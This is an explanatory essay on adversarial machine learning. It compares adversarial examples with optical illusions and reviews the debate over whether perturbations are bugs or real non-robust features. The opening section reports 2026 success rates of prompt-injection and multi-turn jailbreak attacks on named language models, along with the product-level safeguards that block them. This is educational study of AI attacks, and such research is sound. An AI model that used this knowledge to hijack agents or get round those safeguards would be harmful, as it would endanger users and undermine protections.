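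Others argue that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues partly accept this. They say that resistance to typical attacks may have improved, but that resistance to the worst possible attack has barely changed.

### How well models resisted attacks in 2026

Test results from 2026 show large improvements in resistance to prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios where it worked as a browser agent. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent, compared with 5.5 per cent for the earlier Opus 4.8.

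The figure of zero is for the whole product, which scans incoming text for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions. Without these safeguards, the rate was 3.7 per cent for Opus 5 and 0.93 per cent for Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model, which did better. Much of the protection therefore came from software around the model. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that such safeguards protect users but warn that they make a system harder for outsiders to test rigorously.

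Even with zero failures in the 129 scenarios, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, if the scenarios were a random sample. Attackers do not choose their attacks at random, so the rate for attacks designed against this product could be higher. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

OpenAI's own figures from October 2026 show that GPT-6 Sol was more vulnerable to indirect injections, such as text planted in web pages, than to direct ones. Cross reports that the model resisted 99.99 per cent of direct injections in one test and 97.13 per cent of indirect ones. It therefore failed against one direct injection in 10,000 and about one indirect injection in 35.

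The length of the conversation matters too. The technology company Cisco tested 15 models, older than Opus 5 and without added safeguards, using both single messages and longer exchanges. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives these success rates for the attacker:

| Model | Single message | Longer exchange |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
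| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

The ranking of the models depends on the test. GPT-5.4 resisted single-message attacks slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6 but did clearly worse in longer exchanges. Amazon's Nova Micro was the easiest of the five to attack with a single message but became harder in a longer exchange. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut the rate of successful attacks in longer exchanges from 88.3 to 43.5 per cent. The tests also covered content such as hate speech, so many of the attacks that SC Media calls prompt injections are probably jailbreaks in NIST's terms.

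Companies that sell security tools still find weaknesses when they test the newest systems. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider it tested.

Counting successful attacks can mislead developers as well as buyers. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model on one of two collections of successful injections. In three of four tests, the model trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack with new attacks. The researchers think this was at least partly because many of the attacks were the same trick in different words. Changed pixels and misclassified images can be counted unambiguously, but nobody has an equally clear way to tell when two pieces of text are the same attack.

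## The comparison with optical illusions: what it claims and where it fits

People usually explain the field to outsiders using altered pictures rather than poisoned data or planted instructions. Goodfellow, Papernot and four co-authors began their 24 February 2017 post for OpenAI by defining adversarial examples and adding that "they're like optical illusions for machines". They didn't explain the comparison or mention illusions again.

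### Where the phrase came from

The comparison with optical illusions started with *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, whose evolved patterns look like nothing to people but get confident labels from networks. In March 2015, the Cornell news item *Images that fool computer vision raise security concerns* (Steele, 2015) reported that optical illusions can fool computers as they fool people. Jeff Clune, one of the researchers, was more careful. He told The Atlantic that "to some extent these are optical illusions for artificial intelligence", in an interview quoted in the blog post *optical illusions for computers* (2015). He explained that human illusions exploit the particular way people see, while his images exploit the way networks see and so don't fool people.

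Three months before the OpenAI post, *Learning Securely* in Communications of the ACM (listed by the bibliography dblp under Erica Klarreich, November 2016) made a stronger claim and reversed the comparison. It said that human vision has adversarial examples too, "more commonly known as optical illusions", whereas the OpenAI post said only that adversarial examples are like optical illusions.

Goodfellow has also used illusions to stress a difference between brains and models. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an undated post from his time at Google, he starts from the fact that adversarial examples transfer between models. He argues that if brains made the same kind of mistakes, the examples would also transfer to people and "would be optical illusions for us". Since people still see a panda, he concludes that brains do not make those mistakes.

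From 2017 the phrase spread and its meaning widened. In October 2017, Math with Bad Drawings' *5 ways to troll your neural network* listed five "optical illusions for deep learning", some of which were ordinary mistakes that nobody had designed. KDnuggets' *Breaking neural networks with adversarial attacks* (2019) called the altered panda "clearly, an optical illusion — but for the neural network". Researchers now use "illusion" in two further ways. *IllusionVQA* (2024) tests whether models can answer questions about pictures that fool people. In *Illusions in Humans and AI* (2025), Yang, Ye and colleagues use "AI-specific illusions" for both adversarial examples and descriptions of objects that are not in a picture.

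### What psychologists mean by an illusion

Yang and colleagues define a visual illusion as a mismatch between the physical properties of a stimulus and the way people perceive it. The mismatch can be in colour, brightness, size, shape, depth or motion. An illusion is systematic, so it misleads most viewers in the same direction each time they look. Mistaking a coat on a door for a burglar is a different kind of error, because a second look usually corrects it.

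Edward Adelson's Checker Shadow illusion, from 1995, is a picture of a chequerboard with a cylinder casting a shadow across it. A dark square outside the shadow and a light square inside it are exactly the same grey on the page, but the one in the shadow looks much lighter.

The explanation starts from how light reaches the eye:

light from a surface = share of light it reflects × light falling on it

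Suppose a dark square in full light reflects 20 per cent of the 100 units of light that fall on it, and a light square in shadow reflects 50 per cent of the 40 units that reach it. Both send 20 units to the eye. To judge the surfaces, the visual system has to allow for the shadow, which gives 20/100 = 0.2 for the dark square and 20/40 = 0.5 for the light one. This answer is right for a real chequerboard and wrong only as a judgement about the ink on a printed page.

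The Müller-Lyer illusion has two lines of the same length, one ending in arrowheads and the other in fins that spread outwards, away from the line. The line with outward fins looks longer. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* gives one proposed explanation, that people who live among boxes and rectangular rooms learn to expect such shapes. On this view, outward fins suggest the far corner of a room, and arrowheads suggest the near edge of a building. An object's size is roughly the angle it fills at the eye multiplied by its distance. If two lines fill the same angle but one seems 10 per cent farther away, it should look about 10 per cent longer.

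In both explanations, the illusion is a by-product of an assumption that usually helps. Yang and colleagues take this view of illusions in general, and add that some are useful in themselves. For example, human vision exaggerates the contrast at the boundary between light and dark, which helps radiologists notice faint edges between tissues. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, compares sight to feeling water with a finger, which doesn't give the temperature in degrees. The visual system measures differences and contrast instead of exact brightness. In Borji's view, this makes vision far more robust but slightly less accurate, and the inaccuracies appear as illusions.

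### Whether the model perceives something wrongly

The comparison's most basic claim is that the model gets the stimulus wrong. Anyone can check Adelson's squares with a light meter, but no instrument measures whether an altered picture is "really" a panda. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues assume that a small perturbation leaves the true class unchanged, but they concede that it is philosophically difficult to define the real class of an image that isn't a picture of a real object. The claim fits if their assumption holds, though some researchers doubt that the model is mistaken at all.

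The word "perceives" is harder to defend than "wrongly". Someone looking at the Müller-Lyer lines can report both that one looks longer and that they are equal. A classifier gives only one label, which could stand for either how the picture looks or what the object is. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) discusses a suggestion by the psychologists Zhou and Firestone that networks may capture how things look to people but cannot distinguish that from what things are, which they were not trained to do. If that is right, the panda error is more like the mistake of a person who believes every illusion than like an illusion itself.

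### Whether the error is systematic

Like optical illusions, adversarial examples cause systematic errors. A classifier normally gives the same wrong answer each time it receives the same altered picture, other models often make the same mistake, and random noise of the same size as the alteration has little effect.

The method behind an illusion also works on new images. Any grey patch tends to look lighter on a dark background than on a light one. The attack on the toy classifier uses an even simpler method, since the same changes lower the score of any picture by 5 if its pixel values have room to change. In a deep network, the effect of a pattern depends more on the picture, although a single "universal" perturbation can fool a model on most inputs.

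Some adversarial examples work on only one model. The software company Wolfram shows its users how to alter a photograph of a tiger until a network gives it an 83 per cent probability of being a cockroach, and warns that the "optical illusion is network specific". Illusions can vary between people too. In 2015, some viewers saw a dress in a photograph as white and gold, while others saw it as blue and black. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* attributes the disagreement to different expectations about the colour of the light. Adversarial examples and optical illusions therefore cause systematic errors only among models or people that share the relevant assumptions.

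The vision scientists Felix Wichmann and Robert Geirhos object that adversarial examples are far more general than illusions. An attacker can start from almost any picture and choose almost any wrong label, while an illusion needs a special arrangement of shapes or shades. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), Wichmann and Geirhos changed each pixel in a photograph of bananas by at most 1 per cent of the brightness range. Depending on the changes, a standard network labelled the result a baseball, a power drill or a crocodile. Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no change that small could make a person see a crocodile. They say they would love to be proved wrong by an experiment in which viewers look straight at the picture for at least a tenth to a fifth of a second and choose between "banana" and "crocodile".

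They conclude that "none of the visual illusions we know are adversarial examples", which contradicts the wording in Communications of the ACM. But they accept that an adversarial example that did fool people might count as a new type of illusion, so they do not rule out OpenAI's weaker wording. Their conclusion also depends on their definition, which requires a small change to an ordinary picture. Goodfellow's definition requires only that someone designed the input to cause a mistake, and an artist's illusion would meet it if the definition covered people as well as models.

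### Whether the error exposes hidden rules

Clune had this claim in mind, and Math with Bad Drawings makes it too. Psychologists value illusions because they reveal the shortcuts the brain takes. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes a precise version of the method, in which an experimenter shows a pattern to one eye until an illusory effect builds up, then tests the other eye. If the effect carries over, it must arise in the cortex, where signals from the two eyes have already met; otherwise, it arises earlier. Such experiments located functions inside a living brain without surgery and earned illusions the nickname "the psychologists' microelectrode".

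Adversarial examples have served a similar purpose. They led Goodfellow and his colleagues to the idea that deep networks behave too much like linear models. But what they reveal is harder to put into words than the rule behind the Checker Shadow, "allow for the shadow". Elsayed and colleagues point out that people find no meaningful structure in the panda perturbation even when it is magnified. Researchers also have less need of a microelectrode for a network, because they can already read every parameter, but they still have to understand what the parameters do together.

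*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* goes further and argues that both kinds of error have the same cause, an input unlike anything that occurs naturally. A forum post titled *optical illusions are out of distribution errors* makes the same claim. This explanation fits some illusions better than others. For example, a photograph of a real chequerboard in a real shadow has the same effect as Adelson's drawing, even though the scene is a natural one.

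A more serious disagreement is about whether the model's hidden rules are useful. Yang and colleagues contrast human illusions, which often come from adaptive strategies, with AI errors, which they consider symptoms of brittle representations. The toy classifier suggests this contrast is too sharp. It classifies ordinary pictures accurately by adding up faint clues, and the attack exploits that same process.

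One of the mistakes Math with Bad Drawings describes is even closer to a human illusion. A program that colours black-and-white photographs painted a pink tongue below a puppy's closed mouth, because so many dogs in its training pictures had their tongues out. The program had learned an assumption that was usually right and, without any attacker involved, applied it to a picture where it was wrong.

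Research on context, however, suggests a difference between optical illusions and machine errors. Thomas Serre built a model of the brain connections that may explain why surroundings change how things look (Brown University, 2018). He noted that artificial vision has trouble taking context into account, and hoped that adding similar connections would help. Such systems might then be harder to fool with a sticker on a stop sign. If so, the two kinds of error have nearly opposite causes, since people see some illusions because their vision uses context, while the machine misreads the sign because it uses too little.

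### Whether someone can design the error

People can design both optical illusions and adversarial examples, but Borji points out that a good illusion takes skill and effort, while one step along the gradient is enough for many adversarial examples. A 2018 attempt to automate illusions supports him. Williams and Yampolskiy collected more than 6,000 pictures of illusions and trained a generative adversarial network on them. After seven hours it had produced "nothing of value", according to an extract published by the Genetic Literacy Project. MIT Technology Review's *Neural networks don't understand what optical illusions are* (2018) concluded that illusions were beyond machines for the moment.

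Machines were soon able to generate illusions. *Designing Perceptual Puzzles by Differentiating Probabilistic Programs* (2022) starts from the observation that designing illusions requires a model that fails where people fail, and that ordinary image networks do not. The researchers instead used Bayesian models of vision, which combine the evidence in a picture with prior expectations about the world. They followed a gradient through such a model to find pictures that mislead it, and they report that these pictures also mislead people.

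The difference in effort therefore comes mostly from access to the system's internal workings. An attacker who has a network's parameters can calculate its gradient exactly, but nobody can do this for a brain. Wichmann and Geirhos add that a person's answers vary between trials and depend on what the person saw before. Someone with a good enough model of the perceiver can design an illusion by the same kind of calculation used to design an adversarial example.

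### Illusions need no opponent

The comparison with optical illusions leaves out the attacker. An adversarial example, at least under Goodfellow's definition, requires someone who wants the model to fail, and that person can respond to each new defence. Illusions can occur without anyone planning them. Mach bands, the exaggerated edges that help radiologists, appear wherever light meets dark. Even a designed illusion, such as Adelson's picture, does not change when viewers learn how it works.

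The best reply is that intention does not affect the mechanism, since a model makes the same error whether an attacker or an accident arranged the pixels. Evolution can also act as an opponent. Williams and Yampolskiy mention the eye patterns on butterfly wings, which can startle a predator even though it would benefit from learning to ignore them. This reply is useful for understanding perception but not for protecting a system.

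How much adversarial examples matter also depends on whether there is an opponent. Borji considers them more critical than illusions because they are prevalent and can cause serious mistakes, while illusions affect a "tiny sliver" of what people see. But Goodfellow writes that adversarial examples are very unlikely to occur naturally. Both can be right, because such inputs exist close to almost every picture, but a model will rarely receive one unless someone deliberately searches for it.

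### Illusions are usually plain to see

Viewers of the Müller-Lyer illusion can see the arrowheads that mislead them, whereas the change to the panda image is invisible to people. Math with Bad Drawings describes the altered images as illusions that "the human eye can't even detect".

This objection confuses the person looking at the image with the network being fooled. People can't see the perturbation, but the network receives the changed value of every pixel. A person looking at the panda is like a light meter pointed at Adelson's squares, which gives the same reading for both and is not subject to the illusion. The objection also doesn't apply to visible attacks, such as the stickers on road signs. It is therefore weak, though it does explain why the panda surprises people in a way that the chequerboard, which fools the people looking at it, doesn't.

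### Illusions rarely change what a thing is

Most optical illusions distort a quantity such as size, brightness or speed. People who misjudge the brightness of Adelson's squares, for example, still see a chequerboard. An adversarial change to an image can make a classifier mistake one object for another, such as a panda for a gibbon.

Defenders of the comparison can point to ambiguous figures, in which the category a viewer sees does change. Borji's examples include a drawing that shows either a young woman or an old one, and a blend of Albert Einstein and Marilyn Monroe that changes with viewing distance. However, each picture contains enough of both faces to justify either answer, which is why Wichmann and Geirhos treat ambiguous images as a separate group. The altered panda image, by contrast, doesn't contain a gibbon that people can find.

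A better reply is that a classifier can only output a category. The attack changes the underlying score, and the label changes only when that score crosses zero. A small perturbation that lowered the toy classifier's score from +2 to +1 would make the picture score as less like a dog, much as an illusion can make a line look a little shorter. This removes some of the difference, but human vision still seems to keep errors of degree from turning into errors of kind, which many classifiers fail to do.

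### Illusions survive knowledge

A viewer who measures the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still sees them as unequal, but now believes they are equal and can act on that belief.

A plain image classifier has nothing that corresponds to a person's belief that they are seeing an illusion, so nobody can correct its answer by explaining the trick. Its designers can retrain it on altered pictures, but that changes how it processes them, whereas knowledge alone doesn't change how an illusion looks to a person. The best reply to this objection is to compare the person with the whole system instead of the classifier. If a second program detects altered pictures and overrides their labels, the classifier still mislabels them, but the system no longer acts on the mistake.

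Models that accept both pictures and text allow a closer test, and the results in the survey by Yang and colleagues are nearly the reverse of what happens in people. People still see an illusion when they know it is one, whereas in these models text overrode what was in the picture. Some researchers made pictures that resemble famous illusions but contain none, such as two arcs that look different in length because they are. Newer models, including GPT-4o, still got around half of these wrong in 2025. Errors rose sharply when the question falsely implied an illusion, for example by beginning "In this illusion".

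### Attacks with no counterpart

OpenAI's phrase was about adversarial examples only. In his 2018 lecture Goodfellow set them apart from poisoning and from the theft of models. People who use the phrase to explain the whole field stretch it much further. Human life does offer loose parallels to other attacks, but most have little to do with illusions:

| Attack | Nearest human parallel | Where it fails |
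|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Staring at one pattern changes how the next one looks | The effect on people soon wears off, but a poisoned model stays wrong |
| Backdoor | An agent who acts on hearing a code word | The agent hears the word correctly |
| Prompt injection | A forged order from a superior | The reader misjudges who wrote the words, not what they are |
| Model extraction | A psychologist who uses illusions to work out how vision functions | The thief wants a working copy, and correct answers are enough |
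| Membership inference | A flicker of recognition that gives away an acquaintance | The person recognises the face correctly |
| Energy-latency attack | A puzzle that takes up a whole afternoon | The solution may be right |

The strongest case for a wider comparison is the parallel with poisoning. After people watch a waterfall for a minute, the rocks beside it seem to drift upwards. Earlier inputs have changed how the viewer responds to a later, unaltered one, as in a poisoning attack. But this adaptation happens without labels, and normal viewing soon reverses it.

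### Clever Hans

Two of OpenAI's six authors named their own project after Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse did well only if it could see a questioner who knew the answer. It was responding to small, unconscious movements that people made as the taps reached the right number.

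Goodfellow used the Clever Hans story in slides from October 2016 and credited the comparison to Bob Sturm's "Clever Hans, Clever Algorithms". Goodfellow and Papernot also named their software for testing attacks and a blog "cleverhans". In the blog's introductory post, *Breaking things is easy*, Papernot and Goodfellow (2016) wrote that machine learning now works but "may easily be broken".

The story of Hans shows how a system can pass every ordinary test and still fail as soon as somebody interferes, which illusions don't show. Hans's spectators gave him the cue without knowing it, just as a training set in which every dog wears a collar gives one to a classifier. Anyone who knew the cue could have made Hans tap out any number. Hans perceived the movements accurately, so comparing a model to him doesn't imply that the model sees wrongly. But a nod is a single cue that people can notice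 once they know about it, so the story doesn't show that thousands of changes, each too small to matter alone, can add up to a confident error.

### Hallucination

A Wired article, excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Turns Out AI Machines Can Hallucinate*, describes adversarial examples as "like optical (or audio) illusions for AI" and adds that a program that labels a rifle a helicopter almost seems to be hallucinating. Psychologists normally distinguish an illusion, which distorts something that is there, from a hallucination, which is a perception of something that isn't.

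By that standard, the rifle is a poor example of hallucination, because the error depends on the exact pixels in the image and disappears when somebody restores the original ones. The word better suits a network Goodfellow tested, which confidently classified about 70 per cent of random noise samples as horses. It best suits models that describe objects missing from the image. Yang and colleagues explain that in these models, expectations from text often override the image. That usually happens without an attacker, so the comparison covers a common failure of AI systems but little of adversarial machine learning.

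### Camouflage

*Adversarial Examples for human vision*, a web essay, includes among its illusions disruptive coloration, markings that break up an animal's outline so that a predator doesn't recognise it. Unlike other illusions, camouflage involves an opponent. The prey gains when the predator errs, the disguise has drawbacks, and predators that detect it drive the prey to change. Spammers and spam filters have a similar relationship, so of these illusions, camouflage is the best comparison for evasion attacks in security.

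Camouflage is a less helpful comparison for the panda image. A moth on bark is hard for people to see too, but people have no trouble seeing the panda. Camouflage also mainly hides things, while many attackers want the model to output a particular wrong label. Mimicry, such as a harmless fly having a wasp's stripes, is closer to that aim.

### Artifacts

Buckner proposes a comparison with lens flare, which requires neither an opponent nor a mind. A flare in a photograph comes from the way light passes through the lens. It isn't an object in the scene or a mistake by the photographer. It can even be useful for prediction, since it gives a clue to where the sun was. Buckner thinks some patterns that networks respond to may be artifacts of this kind, while others may be real features of the world that people cannot perceive. He wants researchers to develop a theory for telling them apart.

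## Whether adversarial examples are errors or real patterns people do not use

An optical illusion makes people see something wrongly, so the comparison assumes that a fooled model has got something wrong too. Whether it has depends on why adversarial examples exist. If the perturbation that changes a network's label from "panda" to "gibbon" is meaningless noise, the network has made a mistake. But the perturbation might contain a faint pattern that is more common in photographs of gibbons, in which case the network has detected something real that people can't see.

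### Pockets and straight lines

Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets of the input space. The pockets would be so rare that an ordinary test picture almost never falls into one, yet so densely scattered that almost every picture has one nearby. Szegedy and colleagues compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line but take up none of its length.

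A year later Goodfellow and colleagues found evidence against the idea that these errors lie in tiny pockets. When they moved a picture steadily in the direction given by the signs of the gradient, the model gave wrong labels over a continuous stretch. They attributed this to the near-linear behaviour of deep networks, which lets thousands of small changes add up as they do in the toy classifier. This also helps explain transfer, since two models are more likely to share a broad region of error than a tiny pocket. They still thought the models were at fault, and compared them to a Potemkin village, a row of false fronts that looks convincing only from the expected direction.

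Near-linearity probably doesn't fully explain adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) points out that some adversarial examples depend on places where a network is far from linear, and that less linear classifiers have not turned out more robust.

### Errors in noise imply errors nearby

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connect adversarial examples to a more familiar failing, which is that classifiers make mistakes on grainy pictures. Suppose a picture lies at a distance d from a flat decision boundary, and random noise with a standard deviation of σ changes every pixel value. Most of that noise moves the picture parallel to the boundary and does no harm. If the noise carries the picture across the boundary in a share μ of cases, then

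d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share μ of the curve below it. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33 and the boundary is 0.23 away. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.54, from the original. An attacker who heads straight for the boundary therefore needs to go only about one twenty-fourth as far. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would be only 0.17 away, closer than the boundary.

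The boundaries of real networks are not flat, but Ford and colleagues found that the formula predicted the distance to the nearest known error fairly well for several networks. With noise of 0.08, one ImageNet network labelled 0.1 per cent of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, an attack found an error at 0.024.

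They also apply a theorem showing that, for a given error rate, no boundary, whatever its shape, keeps the typical noisy copy farther from an error than a flat one does. If 1 per cent of the noisy copies in the earlier example are misclassified, at least half of all the noisy copies must lie within 0.23 of an error.

This argument starts from errors on noisy pictures, so it does not fully support the summary sometimes given of it, that any imperfect classifier in many dimensions has errors close to every input. A classifier could in principle get some clean pictures wrong while leaving a wide margin around the rest. But that margin is hard to achieve, because moving a flat boundary from 0.23 to 0.5 away requires cutting the error rate under the same noise from one in a hundred to about one in 3.5 million.

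On this account, an adversarial example is just the nearest of many ordinary mistakes. Ilyas and colleagues note that this does not explain why classifiers make mistakes in noise at all. Their answer is that classifiers rely on faint patterns, which noise easily obscures.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is zero and its variance is one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

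E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst permitted change, δ, to each input:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. For example, the toy classifier's score separates dogs from cats, but an attack with an ε of 0.05 reverses its sign. Ordinary training uses such features as readily as ears or tails because it is designed only to lower the average loss.

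### Training on the wrong labels

To find out whether adversarial perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues carried out an unusual experiment:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. They chose a target class for each training picture and perturbed the picture slightly until the classifier gave it that label.
3. They replaced the picture's correct label with the target class, so that a picture of a dog might now have the label "frog".
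4. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these pictures and labels alone.
5. They tested the new classifier on ordinary, unaltered pictures with correct labels.

The changes were small. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who spread the maximum total change evenly could alter each pixel value by about two brightness steps out of 255. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. If the perturbations were meaningless, a classifier trained on this set should have learned nothing useful.

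| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, target chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, target always the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet sorts some of ImageNet's photographs into nine broad groups, such as dogs and birds. Guessing would give 10 per cent on CIFAR-10.

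The last row has the lowest accuracy but is the most informative. In that version, every dog had the label "frog", every cat had the label "deer", and so on. A classifier that learned from visible shapes would call an ordinary dog a frog and score close to zero. The new classifier gave the correct label 43.7 per cent of the time and the shifted label only 16.2 per cent, so it had learned mainly from the perturbations.

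Ilyas and colleagues repeated this version with perturbations made against an adversarially trained classifier, which should make little use of non-robust features. The result reversed, with the new classifier giving the correct label 5.8 per cent of the time and the shifted label 65.5 per cent.

The experiment shows that standard attacks insert patterns that also help to classify ordinary pictures, and that networks learn these patterns even when the visible shapes suggest a different label. It also suggests why adversarial examples transfer between models, since models trained on similar data are likely to learn the same patterns. Of five network designs, those that learned most from the mislabelled pictures were also fooled most often by examples made for the original network.

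Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their findings do not show that every adversarial example relies on real patterns that people do not use. "Gibbon" is also still the wrong answer for a picture of a panda, because a pattern that is a good sign of gibbons in ordinary photographs can be misleading when someone has deliberately added it.

In a companion experiment, they rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training pictures to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. A network trained in the ordinary way on these pictures was 48.2 per cent accurate under a weak attack, compared with 4.5 per cent for one trained on the original pictures. They concluded that vulnerability comes partly from the data. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a stronger attack, using an ε of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The network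 trained on the rebuilt pictures was then only 2.0 per cent accurate, compared with 61.6 per cent for an adversarially trained network.

### Objections and replies

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the work. Ilyas and his co-authors answered them in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019).

One worry was that visible features had leaked into the perturbations. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can change it by only 0.1. The feature is robust because the attacker can't reverse its sign. If the new labels are random, the feature is at first uncorrelated with them. But the attack moves it by 0.1 towards each new label, and a classifier can learn from that slight correlation. Goh (2019) calculated in *Robust Feature Leakage* that robust features could account for at least 23.5 of the roughly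 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random-target version. The next-class version avoids this problem because its robust features are strongly correlated with the wrong label.

Eric Wallace argued that the second classifier had merely acquired knowledge from the first, which had trained on correct labels. Engstrom and colleagues agreed with this description but did not consider it an objection. They replied that the knowledge could only have passed through the perturbations, which must therefore have contained something useful.

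Goh also found a gap in the definition. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), he described a feature made by adding a useless, fragile quantity to a useful, robust one. The sum counts as useful and non-robust, although an attacker would exploit only the useless part. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that their definition allows this, but replied that their results rule it out as the main explanation, because perturbations that changed only useless quantities could not have taught the second classifier to recognise ordinary pictures.

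The most important objection, Nakkiran's (2019) *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, used a new attack to find perturbations that fooled one network but not ten others trained in the same way from different starting weights. These perturbations fooled the intended network 98.6 per cent of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for a standard attack. When Nakkiran repeated the next-class experiment with the new perturbations, the second classifier gave the correct label for just 2.5 per cent of ordinary pictures and the shifted label for 75.9 per cent. It had learned from the visible shapes because the perturbations contained nothing useful for it to learn.

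Even with a standard attack that limited the change to each pixel, Nakkiran's second classifier gave the shifted label 40.4 per cent of the time and the correct label 23.7 per cent of the time. The preference for hidden patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found therefore depends on the details of the attack.

Nakkiran also built a task with no hidden patterns. Every picture was almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little noise, and one label in ten was wrong. A simple rule could classify the pictures correctly even when every pixel changed by up to 0.9, on a scale from −1 to 1. But changes of 0.01 were enough to make a network misclassify pictures if it had been trained until it memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

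Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to deny that such bugs exist. They had claimed that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because standard attacks could still exploit useful features.

### How common the two kinds are

Both sides agreed that adversarial examples can come from bugs or from useful features, but disagreed on how many come from each. Crawford and colleagues estimated the shares in January 2026. They attacked one network and showed the altered pictures to four others trained in the same way. If the four barely changed their answers, the researchers attributed the attack to a bug in the first network. If the answers changed about as much as they would between ordinary pictures of the two classes, the researchers concluded that the attack had altered features of the data.

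The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that were bugs, using the loosest of their three cut-offs:

| ε, in steps out of 255 | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16 | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32 | not reported | 3.5% |

Bugs therefore account for most of the smallest perturbations that fool an ordinary network, but for almost none at an ε of 8, the usual setting in tests of defences. Bugs are also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues made perturbations of Nakkiran's kind and then randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured the pictures, the network returned to the correct label 85.7 per cent of the time, whereas pictures altered by a standard attack kept the wrong label 95.1 per cent of the time.

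These figures assume that separately trained networks agree only about patterns in the data. They could also share a flaw.

### Artefacts

A third possibility, which Buckner illustrates with lens flare, is that some of these patterns are artefacts of the network's own processing. He gives a closer example from mathematics. Adding up smooth waves to imitate a sudden step produces an overshoot beside the step, and adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never removes it. The overshoot reliably shows where the step is, but the height of the signal there is wrong.

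An artefact can therefore be both useful and misleading. Buckner's example of real patterns that people can't detect is the colour contrasts in plumage that many birds see because they have four kinds of colour receptor.

He connects the problem to a riddle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald seen so far fits "grue" as well as it fits "green", so the evidence alone can't explain why people expect the next one to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution favoured people who attended to properties that had proved reliable. Networks lack that history, so they may learn predictive patterns that no person would consider.

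One test Buckner suggests is whether a pattern still appears when researchers change the learning method. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They made one set of pictures containing mainly robust features and another containing mainly non-robust ones, then trained networks on each in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. The other three used no labels and taught a network to match altered copies of a picture, fill in missing patches or remove noise. They then measured how accurate a simple classifier was when it used what each network had learned, and compared this with the accuracy the same method gave on ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with robust features was at least 79 per cent of the ordinary level under every method, while with non-robust features it fell to 31 per cent of that level in the worst case.

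Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. This favours Buckner's artefact interpretation, but not decisively. They extracted the features from a network trained with labels, which gave training with labels an advantage. A pattern can also be a real sign of a class without helping a network fill in a missing patch of an image.

Some non-robust features may be fragments of things people do recognise. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of pattern. The first kind is small and looks meaningless alone but is linked to robust features. A few pixels of fur texture might be an example. The second kind is a quirk of the data set.

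### How networks store features

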